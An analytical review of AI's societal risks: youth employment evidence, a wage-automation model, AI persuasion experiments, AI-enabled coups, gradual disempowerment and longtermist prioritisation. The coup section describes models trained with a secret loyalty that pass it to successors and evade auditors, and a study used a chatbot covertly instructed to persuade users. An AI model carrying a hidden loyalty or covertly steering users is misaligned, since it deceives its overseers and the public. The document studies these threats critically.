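In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), the Banque de France reports a pattern like the American one. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others, while total headcount has not discernibly fallen. The comparison cannot rule out some other shock that hit the exposed occupations at the same time. The fall in permanent hiring could also reflect firms hiring young people on temporary contracts instead.

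By contrast, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found no statistically significant difference in employment growth within each age group between jobs that AI might replace, jobs where it would more likely assist the worker, and jobs with low exposure. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment grew by roughly 5% among people aged 15 to 29, compared with 10% among those aged 30 to 49. The younger group had slower growth in both exposed and unexposed jobs.

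This is good evidence against a large general effect, but it could miss a narrow one. The younger group includes teenagers with shop jobs, and the category of replaceable jobs includes both retail salespeople and software engineers. Mehdi and Frenette did find that, among people who write code for a living, employment grew for those aged 30 to 49 and stagnated for those under 30. They also cannot separate the effects of AI from those of a surge in immigration, the aftermath of the pandemic and a trade dispute with the United States, which could equally have hidden an AI effect or looked like one.

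A newer Statistics Canada study looked at hiring directly. MoneySense summarised its conclusion in the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, and Head Topics reported that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Yet Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people in exposed occupations have found it increasingly hard to get work, with no matching rise in job losses. According to The Logic, the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. Both findings may be right, because the Bank's comparison starts before the pandemic and includes workers of all ages. The Bank's researchers do not attribute the change to AI alone.

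Weak hiring is common to these findings. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in their unemployment to it. AI could cause weak hiring, because it is easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone, but so could employers' uncertainty about the future. The American and French results make it likely that young people in jobs exposed to AI face a real problem, but they don't establish how much of it is due to AI.

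### How wages can fall while output grows

DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers, but it can also make them more productive, which raises the demand for labour. Existing studies do not yet show which effect will be larger, though economic models can show which factors this depends on.

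Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), model work as tasks that machines take over from the simplest to the most complex. Wages then depend on whether automation, which pushes workers into fewer tasks, outpaces investment in machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the race. An economy has L = 100 workers and K machines. In any automated task, one machine does as much as one worker. Each task receives an equal share of spending, and machines can do a share *a* of the tasks. As long as machines are plentiful and some tasks still need people:

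output = (K ÷ a)ᵃ × (L ÷ (1 − a))¹⁻ᵃ

wage = (1 − a) × output ÷ L

Once machines can do everything, workers and machines are interchangeable, so output is simply K + L and the wage is 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 400 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 75% | 400 | 496 | 1.24 | 25% |
| 75% | 800 | 835 | 2.09 | 25% |
| 100% | 800 | 900 | 1.00 | 11% |
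| 100% | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.00 | 1% |

When the share of tasks done by machines rises from half to three-quarters, output grows by 24% and wages fall by 38%, because the same number of workers now compete for half as many tasks. Doubling the number of machines then raises wages slightly above their starting level. Under full automation, adding machines no longer raises wages. Output can grow more than tenfold while the wage stays at 1, because an extra worker adds only as much output as an extra machine would.

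The key assumption is that there is a limit to how complex human work can get, and that machines eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks. People might also keep paying for human nurses, teachers or judges after machines could do the work, which would have a similar effect. In 2026 the economy is far from the bottom rows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted by changing how many young people they employ, with no comparable change in base pay.

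### Forecasts

In January 2026 Dario Amodei repeated a warning he had first given in 2025, that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years while economic growth sped up. The window runs to 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast. As a rough comparison, the ADP figures show that the shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs widened by four points in 11 months. At that pace it would reach about 36% by mid-2030, which is less than half even if AI caused all of it. The effect would have to accelerate for Amodei's forecast to come true. He expects it to because, he argues, AI is improving quickly across most kinds of mental work at once, which leaves displaced workers few similar jobs to move into.

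Economists have been more cautious. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists and AI specialists, the economists generally expected American growth and employment to stay fairly close to past trends. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected faster growth and a marked fall in the share of adults who work or look for work. Given what AI systems achieved in 2026, the second forecast is probably more useful, though it still describes a change spread over decades.

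Employers' expectations are closer to the economists' view than to Amodei's. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. These expectations matter because employers decide whom to hire, though they may misjudge technology that does not exist yet.

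### Persuasion in the laboratory and in daily use

Public debate is harder to measure than employment, and the two main experiments of 2026 seem at first to contradict each other.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters, and canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

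| Human persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI was still more persuasive. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the conditions that number predicted persuasion very well.

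Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who had heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This is the most troubling result for public knowledge, because accuracy then depends on whoever builds or instructs the AI.

The AI was also better than canvassers at persuading people to donate. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

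Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 American voters and built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice. After four weeks to get used to it, some participants received a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so only in passing, when the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about the policy.

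Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one question as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The hidden campaign moved 1% of voters and the open conversation moved 21%. The 1% estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so a shift large enough to decide a close election remains possible.

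One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had seen any mention of basic income. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home screen, but 40% of users still never saw a mention. Low exposure explains only part of the difference, though. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did see a mention, it would average 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, among them, which is a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the difference is probably due to dose, because a passing remark contains far fewer claims than the dozens that made Hackenburg's AI so effective. A side experiment supports this explanation: when Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

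Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades people who have sat down to discuss an issue, while Velez and colleagues measured how well it persuades people who haven't. A chatbot company that wanted to steer voters would have to do so fairly openly, so users and regulators could notice. A campaign that messages voters directly doesn't need secrecy, but it does need people to reply and keep talking. Its effect on voters would also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

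### What ordinary policy could reverse

Governments know how to treat the kind of disruption measured so far. Income support can carry people through a longer search for work, and hiring subsidies can make it worthwhile for employers to take on beginners. Governments can use both without settling whether AI or interest rates caused the problem. *The Weakest Link* finds that unemployment early in a career can do lasting damage to a person's earnings, so speed still matters. This harm is serious for the people affected, but it does not stop the next generation from doing better.

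Falling wages are reversible in principle too, even under full automation. In the example above, workers earned 200 in total at the start and 100 once 800 machines could do everything. A tax of 12.5% on the machines' income of 800 would restore the lost 100, and the owners would keep 700, more than three times what they began with. With 10,000 machines, a tax of 1% would be enough. A tax can make up the loss because automation makes the economy richer, but it may not work politically. Owners can move machines to another country, some countries will have few machines to tax, and workers who are no longer needed may have lost the political leverage to get one passed.

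Governments can act quickly when they want to. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the economy, the US Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Both the shock and the payment were temporary, whereas mass automation would require permanent payments.

The 2026 evidence therefore supports more work on disruption, particularly on young people's first jobs and the accuracy of persuasive AI, but it does not yet support treating these harms as urgently as a catastrophe that could kill billions of people. To justify that urgency, the losses would have to become far larger and arrive faster than taxes and benefits could adjust, and preparing in advance would have to achieve much more than reacting afterwards. A moderate disruption could also justify it if it did permanent damage by disabling the means of correcting it. For example, if AI persuasion decided an election, voters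 could reverse the result at the next one, unless the winners had used their term to make sure they could not lose.

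## How obedient AI could permanently disempower most people

People can reverse the disruptions measured so far because they can still vote, strike, stop paying taxes or refuse to carry out orders. If obedient AI permanently took all of these powers away from most people, the disruption would be existential, even if nobody died and every AI system did what somebody asked. Qureshi therefore counts a small group's lasting power over everyone else as an existential risk, alongside loss of control to AI.

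Power is already very unequal. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the three richest men together own about $1 trillion, and nearly six billion people cannot vote in a free and fair election. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, so even the most powerful people need a lot of cooperation from others. AI could end that need, either abruptly through a coup or slowly without anyone planning it.

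### Coups that need no soldiers

Anyone who wants to seize a government today has to persuade many people to help, or at least to stand aside. They need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to turn up, and any of these people can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the parliament held back, and legislators got inside and voted the order down within hours.

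*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains that if robots and AI agents could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, a leader would no longer need those people's consent. 80,000 Hours gives two examples of how many people large projects have required without such AI: the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. The Manhattan Project is an awkward example because most of its workers did not know they were building a bomb, though they could still have resigned.

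Replacing people would not be enough by itself, because the machines might still obey the law or a chain of command with many people in it. Davidson and colleagues therefore also worry about AI systems that are loyal to one person, and about a few people having sole access to the strongest models.

AI systems could be openly loyal to one person. An army might train its AI systems to obey the head of state, who could then order them to arrest the legislature. A secret loyalty would be harder to stop. Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave normally while working for one person's ends. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on until armies and ministries were using models that obeyed that person instead of the people who thought they were in command.

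Hackers could reach the same position by breaking into many military systems at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this kind of attack is especially tempting because it disables the enemy and also gives the attacker the enemy's weapons.

Sole access matters because a group with much better AI than anyone else could plan, persuade and hack better than the people trying to stop it. Companies already use some models they have not released, and the gap between these and public models could widen quickly if AI speeds up its own development. In the most speculative version, the group uses its lead to build a secret army from nothing. The army might not need to be large. 80,000 Hours notes that, even without a technological advantage, a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

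For a coup like this to succeed, several checks would have to fail.

| Check | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Soldiers and police refuse orders | Machines loyal to the plotters have replaced them |
| Officials and workers stop cooperating | AI systems can run the ministries and the economy without them |
| Auditors discover a secret loyalty | The plotters' models are too advanced for the auditors' tools |
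| Courts, legislators and journalists raise the alarm | They rely on AI advisers that the plotters control |
| Rivals fight back with AI of their own | One project has pulled too far ahead |

All five checks seem unlikely to fail together if their failures are independent. If each has a 20% chance of failing, all five fail in about 1 attempt in 3,000. But if the army, the ministries, the auditors and the courts all use one company's models, a single secret loyalty in those models could defeat the first four checks at once. If there is a 20% chance of that and a 20% chance that rivals fail too, the plot succeeds in 1 attempt in 25. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it would help for different institutions to use AI from different developers. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar wanted several branches of government to have access to the best systems.

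Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and democracies rarely decline all the way to dictatorship. But that record comes from a time when seizing power took a lot of people. No country yet has an army that could fight without human soldiers, so the danger depends on decisions that governments have yet to make, such as whose orders their military AI will follow.

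### Why a dictatorship might not end

Every past autocracy that fell was brought down by human weakness or outside force. Rulers died, inner circles turned on them, crowds rose up or foreign armies invaded. A coup is an existential catastrophe only if the regime it creates can avoid or survive all of these, perhaps for centuries or longer.

AI would help a regime most with the internal threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and regularly replace its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never faded. Copying a model would preserve a way of interpreting a constitution or scripture as well as its words, whereas until now each generation has had to decide what the words mean. Surveillance and reliable lie detection could expose dissenters before they found one another.

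However, a frozen model would get steadily worse at dealing with a changing world, and updating it would risk changing its loyalties. Developers in 2026 cannot reliably predict which values a round of training will produce, and a dictator's engineers would face the same problem. These weaknesses matter less if the regime has no rivals that could exploit them, so a lot depends on whether other countries can keep up.

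Normally they can. If two economies grow at the same steady rate and one starts ahead, it stays ahead by the same proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how this changes if growth itself keeps accelerating. In their example, an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead of its rival on the same path:

leader's size ÷ rival's size = e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1)

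The leader begins 2.7 times as large as its rival. It is 20 times as large after one unit of time and nearly 150 times as large after two, without doing anything to hold its rival back. Even ordinary differences in growth rates produce large gaps over time. If the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020 instead of about 3%, it would now be roughly the size of Germany's.

The example leaves out that rivals can copy a leader's methods, poach its staff or steal its models. Growth also cannot accelerate forever. 80,000 Hours adds that an intelligence explosion might stall and let rivals catch up, and that almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, has an interest in preventing extreme power concentration. These are good reasons to doubt that one person or company would rule the world.

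Competition between states may not preserve most people's influence. Several dictatorships with automated armies could deter one another indefinitely, as nuclear powers do, without any of them needing its own citizens. Competition protects people only if a state has to treat them well in order to compete, and AI might remove that need.

### Institutions that stop needing people

A society could lose this protection without anyone plotting to remove it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people's interests, if imperfectly. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The other is that they all need human labour and thought to work, so a society that badly neglects its people tends to do badly itself. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may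 be more important, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need its people.

People have money to spend mainly because others need their work. Wages have made up about 60% of American income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because they earn a living from it, and their customers can buy it because they earn a living too. If AI does the work instead, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want.

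Competition could disempower most people even if no firm intends it. A company that insists on slow human oversight loses business to one that lets its AI decide. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a hypothetical company whose share price plummets after the board overrules its AI, because the AI had the better strategy. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them less able to compete even before the AI arrives.

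Culture depends on people to hold ideas and pass them on. Harmful ideas can spread, but a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and circulate most of what people read could weaken this limit, because an idea could then persist and spread without benefiting its human audience. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

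Sydney spread because people found it entertaining, so it is not an example of culture developing independently of human taste. The persuasion experiments are also mildly reassuring, since eight weeks of hidden argument barely changed anyone's opinion, but they were short and tested only one policy. Großmann raises the possibility that living with AI systems gradually changes the values people use to judge them, for instance by making people more willing to let AI act on its own. Such a change would be hard to call a failure, because by then most people would approve of it. Culture is still the part of the argument with the least evidence.

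States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the spread of public education and political rights. Even autocrats have had to educate their workers, which the paper says helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan two generations later. States that live on oil money show the danger of losing this need, because they can pay off the army and the elite without asking ordinary citizens for much.

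### A state that lives on taxes from AI firms

Suppose a country's government collects $100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on workers. After automation, it collects $300 billion, nearly all of it from AI firms. Suppose also that the largest company's share of all company taxes rises from 5% to 40%, and that spending $10 billion on schools raises the taxes workers pay by 15%.

| | Before automation | After automation |
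|---|---|---|
| Taxes from workers | $80 billion | $15 billion |
| Taxes from companies | $20 billion | $285 billion |
| Workers' taxes lost if half of them strike for a year | 40% of revenue | 2.5% of revenue |
| Taxes lost if the largest company moves abroad | 1% of revenue | 38% of revenue |
| Treasury's net gain from the spending on schools | $2 billion | −$7.75 billion |

The government is now three times as rich and could easily afford the schools, but it no longer loses money by closing them. It can withstand a strike that would once have brought it down, but a single firm's threat to leave is now an emergency. Voters can still demand schools, and a decent government will still provide them, but an indifferent government is no longer under the pressure that once made it do so.

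80,000 Hours describes a similar case in its scenario of extreme power concentration, in which AI companies pay most of the federal tax in the United States by 2032. When the president proposes to block a merger between two of these companies, economic models from a council that the companies help run predict collapse. The same companies built the AI advisers that citizens consult, and these advisers argue that the merger is in the national interest. The proposal fails without any use of force.

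Norway is an important exception to the oil comparison. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a large income that does not come from citizens' work. But the Norwegian state still relies on Norwegians to staff its army and ministries and to pay a good part of its taxes, so Norway is a much milder case than the invented country. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that a democracy has a much better chance of surviving the change if its institutions are already strong than if it tries to strengthen them afterwards.

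### How one loss leads to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which these systems might correct one another can also spread harm between them. Governments regulate markets, voters replace governments, and journalists criticise both. But tobacco companies also spent decades using their profits to influence legislators and public attitudes to smoking. Firms that profit from automation could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make further automation easier, then use the proceeds to pay for more lobbying and advertising.

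They also argue that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. The obvious answer to falling wages is to tax AI firms and give everyone an income. In the invented country, half of the $300 billion would pay for a generous one. But citizens would then depend for their living on a government that hardly needed them, which would make a bad government far more dangerous. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read, and giving voters more direct control over the state makes it more vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate voters.

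Despite these trade-offs, moving a burden from a weak institution to a strong one is often sensible. It fails only if the strong one is weakening too. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be, because firms, ministries and media companies are all tempted to replace people with something cheaper and better. That makes the failures correlated, as they are in a coup when everyone buys the same AI model. But they could still happen at different speeds, and a country whose courts changed 20 years later than its economy would have some time to respond.

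### Whether people would notice and resist

Obedient AI could help people keep control. It could explain to each citizen what a proposed law would do, warn them when their influence was shrinking and negotiate on their behalf. 80,000 Hours lists this as one reason to think aligned AI might solve the problem by default, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people as one remedy.

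A brilliant AI adviser could help the striking workers in the invented country understand their position, but their strike would still cost the government only 2.5% of its revenue. Rich people and governments might also have better delegates than everyone else. AI advice would therefore do the most good early, while workers and voters still had enough influence to demand lasting rights in return for their cooperation. Because gradual disempowerment is slow, this is easier than stopping a coup, if people act before they lose their bargaining power.

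Gradual disempowerment is also in tension with the assumption that AI is obedient. If every AI system obeys someone, the firms that no longer need workers still have owners, who could choose to run them differently at any time. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would act too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise, that owners who tried would lose out to competitors, and that some AI systems might effectively come to own themselves. The first two replies show that keeping control would be expensive, but not that it would be impossible. An owner who could give a different order but prefers the profits has not lost control in the sense that Sienicki and Sienicki require for an existential catastrophe.

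Humanity might keep control of its future while most people lose their share of that control. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that ownership is already much more concentrated than income. Someone who owns no shares and cannot sell their labour has no say in what the owners decide. If the owners keep control, power will probably become concentrated. Spreading ownership widely, for instance through public funds that hold shares for every citizen, would protect people better, as long as citizens could really direct the funds.

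Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, while real societies also produce movements, strikes and bans that counteract it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the AI arrives.

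This is a good objection to any forecast that people will lose power gradually and without disruption. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they write far more about why resistance might fail than about how it might succeed. Conflict may not restore people's influence, however. A frightened government might respond to unrest with automated police, and a leader might use the crisis as a pretext for the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Resistance makes the course of events less predictable, and it is most likely to succeed while governments still need the people who are resisting.

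Some people also doubt that the result would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours concedes that humans might flourish under benevolent AI management, or might one day choose to hand over the future. It worries about a handover that few people would endorse and nobody could undo. It says it is very uncertain how likely that is, which seems right, because the argument gives good reasons to expect people's bargaining power to fall but much weaker reasons to expect it to reach zero everywhere and stay there.

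### Decisive and accumulative risk

Gradual disempowerment does not fit the usual picture of an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, whose definition many researchers use, reserved the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh keeps Ord's account of the outcome but does not require a single decisive event. The paper calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, and accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

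Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, although a healthier society might have survived any of these shocks.

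The least convincing step is the last one, from collapse to permanent loss. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered from it within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues better explain why a loss might be permanent, because in their account people lose the means of reversing it.

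*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) nevertheless treats the two accounts as one pathway, which it classes as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. This hides a difference in their warning signs. Society visibly falls apart in Kasirzadeh's account, whereas people in Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario may grow richer every year as their influence disappears.

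Kasirzadeh argues that accumulative risk makes it a mistake to treat social and existential risks as separate categories. She is right that job losses, surveillance and disinformation can contribute to an existential catastrophe. But misaligned and obedient AI differ in whose goals they pursue, not in how the harm unfolds, so either could pose a decisive or an accumulative risk.

| | Abrupt | Gradual |
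|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | AI systems seize control in a takeover | AI systems with unintended goals slowly come to run the economy |
| Obedient AI | A few people seize power in a coup | Institutions stop needing people, and most people lose their influence |

Accumulative risk therefore blurs the line between the two reasons for prioritising AI safety, because it means that AI can be an existential risk without being misaligned. The line is still useful because perfect alignment would prevent both outcomes in the upper row and neither in the lower one. The speed at which a risk develops matters for deciding how to monitor it. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of advanced AI for decisive risks, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings for accumulative ones. A coup calls for central oversight even though the AI involved is obedient, since a network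 that shares findings once a year would learn of it too late.

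## Weighing the two when the far future counts most

An AI takeover and an endless human dictatorship could each permanently determine humanity's future, so calling both existential doesn't settle which one an additional researcher should work on. One way to compare them starts from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in choosing what to do now. The argument for this view is arithmetical. If civilisation would otherwise last 10 billion years on average, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million adds an average of 10,000 years, which makes almost any benefit limited to people alive today look small.

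### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes this line in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Under Bostrom's later rule of thumb, Maxipok, anyone acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

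Maxipok makes much of the societal disruption argument for AI safety easy to assess. It gives no weight to unemployment from which a country recovers. It gives a permanent dictatorship either full weight or none, depending on whether the dictatorship destroys enough of humanity's potential to count as existential.

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise this all-or-nothing treatment in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*. They imagine that terrorists with biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, even though the future would be worth 95% of its full value with it and 99% on average without it.

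A defender of Maxipok can reply that real futures are rarely like this. Perhaps they fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one nearly as good as possible, so that only moving from the bad cluster to the good one matters. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

A society competent enough to survive might also discover what is good and pursue it. But an immortal dictator could survive without caring about morality, or could avoid hearing good moral arguments. Value might also have a low upper limit, which almost any surviving civilisation would come close to reaching. MacAskill and Assadi answer that badness probably has no matching limit. In that case, surviving futures would not all be close to the best possible, and some could be far worse than extinction.

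The most interesting argument is that the best use of resources might be vastly better than any other, so a civilisation would be enormously valuable if it found that use and worth almost nothing if it didn't. MacAskill and Assadi reply that different groups may control different parts of space. If 30% of the resources went to groups that used them in the best way and the rest went to waste, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. Any other split is also possible, so values need not cluster. This is a good reply if groups can defend their own star systems, which MacAskill and Assadi find plausible because of the distances between stars. If one group could conquer the rest, the future might still be either enormously valuable or worth almost nothing.

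### Surviving times flourishing

If futures can be better or worse by degrees, longtermists need a way to compare raising the chance that humanity survives with improving its future if it does. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell derive one in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025).

They measure the value of a future by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction scores 0. The best feasible future scores 1, and they define it as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The expected value of the future is then:

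P(survive this century) × value if we survive + P(not survive) × value if we don't

Here, humanity "survives" the century if nothing has happened by 2100 that all but guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The second half of the sum is therefore roughly zero by definition.

Civilisation also has to get through later centuries. On a longtermist view, nearly all the value lies very far ahead, so a civilisation that survives this century and dies out in the next few contributes almost nothing. This leaves:

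P(survive this century) × P(survive later, given that we survive this century) × value if we do both

MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing people do now can change the middle term. It then multiplies every option by the same number, and dropping it doesn't change which option comes out best. The result is:

value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for surviving, is the probability that civilisation gets through this century. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if it survives this century and the later ones.

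Suppose that S, the chance of survival, is 80% and F, the value of the future if we survive, is 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Raising S by one point gives 81% × 10% = 8.1%, a gain of 0.1 points. Raising F by one point gives 80% × 11% = 8.8%, a gain of 0.8 points. The gain from F is eight times as large because a point of F is multiplied by an 80% chance of survival, while a point of S is multiplied by a future worth only 10%.

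Problems differ in size, though, so MacAskill and Trammell prefer to ask what happens if people solve the same share of each. S is 20 points short of 100%, and closing 1% of that gap raises S to 80.2% and the value of the future from 8% to 8.02%. F is 90 points short, and closing 1% of that gap raises F to 10.9% and the value of the future to 8.72%. The gains are 0.02 and 0.72 points, so the work on flourishing does 36 times as much good. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives another comparison, in which raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every risk to survival, because 80% × 12.5% and 100% × 10% both equal 10%.

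In general, the relative scale of the two problems is:

scale of F's shortfall ÷ scale of S's shortfall = S × (1 − F) ÷ (F × (1 − S))

The ratio is exactly 1 when S and F are equal, and flourishing is the bigger problem whenever F is lower than S.

| S | F | Scale of flourishing relative to survival |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 80% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 31% | 10% | 4 |

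The bottom row uses the 69% chance of AI catastrophe that Soares's probabilities imply and ignores other dangers. Even for someone that pessimistic, flourishing is the bigger problem if F is only 10%. For an optimist about F, survival is the bigger problem, as the row above shows. The argument therefore depends much more on how good the future would be if people survive than on the usual question of how likely survival is.

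### Whether a good future would be good enough

Even a world of peace and plenty could have an F far below 10% if a much better world were feasible. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target and that people are unlikely to aim at it. They worry that future people could make a serious moral mistake, for example about how to treat digital minds, without noticing what they had lost.

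How much value such a mistake would lose depends partly on whether value keeps growing with size. In an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill described a "common-sense eutopia": a very large and happy population, free from war, that restores the Earth and lives within the solar system for five billion years. Civilisation could in principle reach about 10²² stars. If twice as many equally happy people are always twice as good, this eutopia achieves less than one part in 10²² of the possible value, and its F is practically zero.

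MacAskill found that hard to believe, because it implies that people should give up the eutopia for a gamble with near-certain extinction and a 1 in 10²² chance of an ideal society across all the stars. He was also uneasy about a much less extreme gamble, with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a eutopia 20 times the size. If value grows in proportion to size, this gamble is worth twice as much on average as keeping the original eutopia, so by the simple calculation, people should take it.

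Anyone who refuses these gambles probably thinks that extra people add less and less value. That makes a high F much more plausible, since an ordinary good future might then have most of the value of the best one. MacAskill pointed out that other views also have serious problems, and that longtermism doesn't require value to grow in proportion to the number of people. He is right about longtermism, but the 36-fold ratio is less secure, because someone with fairly ordinary moral views could reasonably put F above 80% and conclude that survival is the bigger problem.

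### From scale to priority

Scale is only one of the three measures in common use. MacAskill and Trammell also guess at the other two.

| Measure | Flourishing compared with survival |
|---|---|
| Scale | About 100 times greater |
| Neglectedness | 10 to 100 times greater |
| Tractability | 10 to 100 times lower |

They say the last two roughly cancel and conclude that work on flourishing is at least in the same ballpark of priority as work on survival. But if the last two cancel, the factor of 100 for scale remains. The least favourable guesses give 100 × 10 ÷ 100 = 10, and the most favourable give 100 × 100 ÷ 10 = 1,000. Even with the 36 from the worked example in place of 100, the range is 3.6 to 360. The guesses imply that an extra person does far more good by working on flourishing, which is a much stronger claim than "same ballpark".

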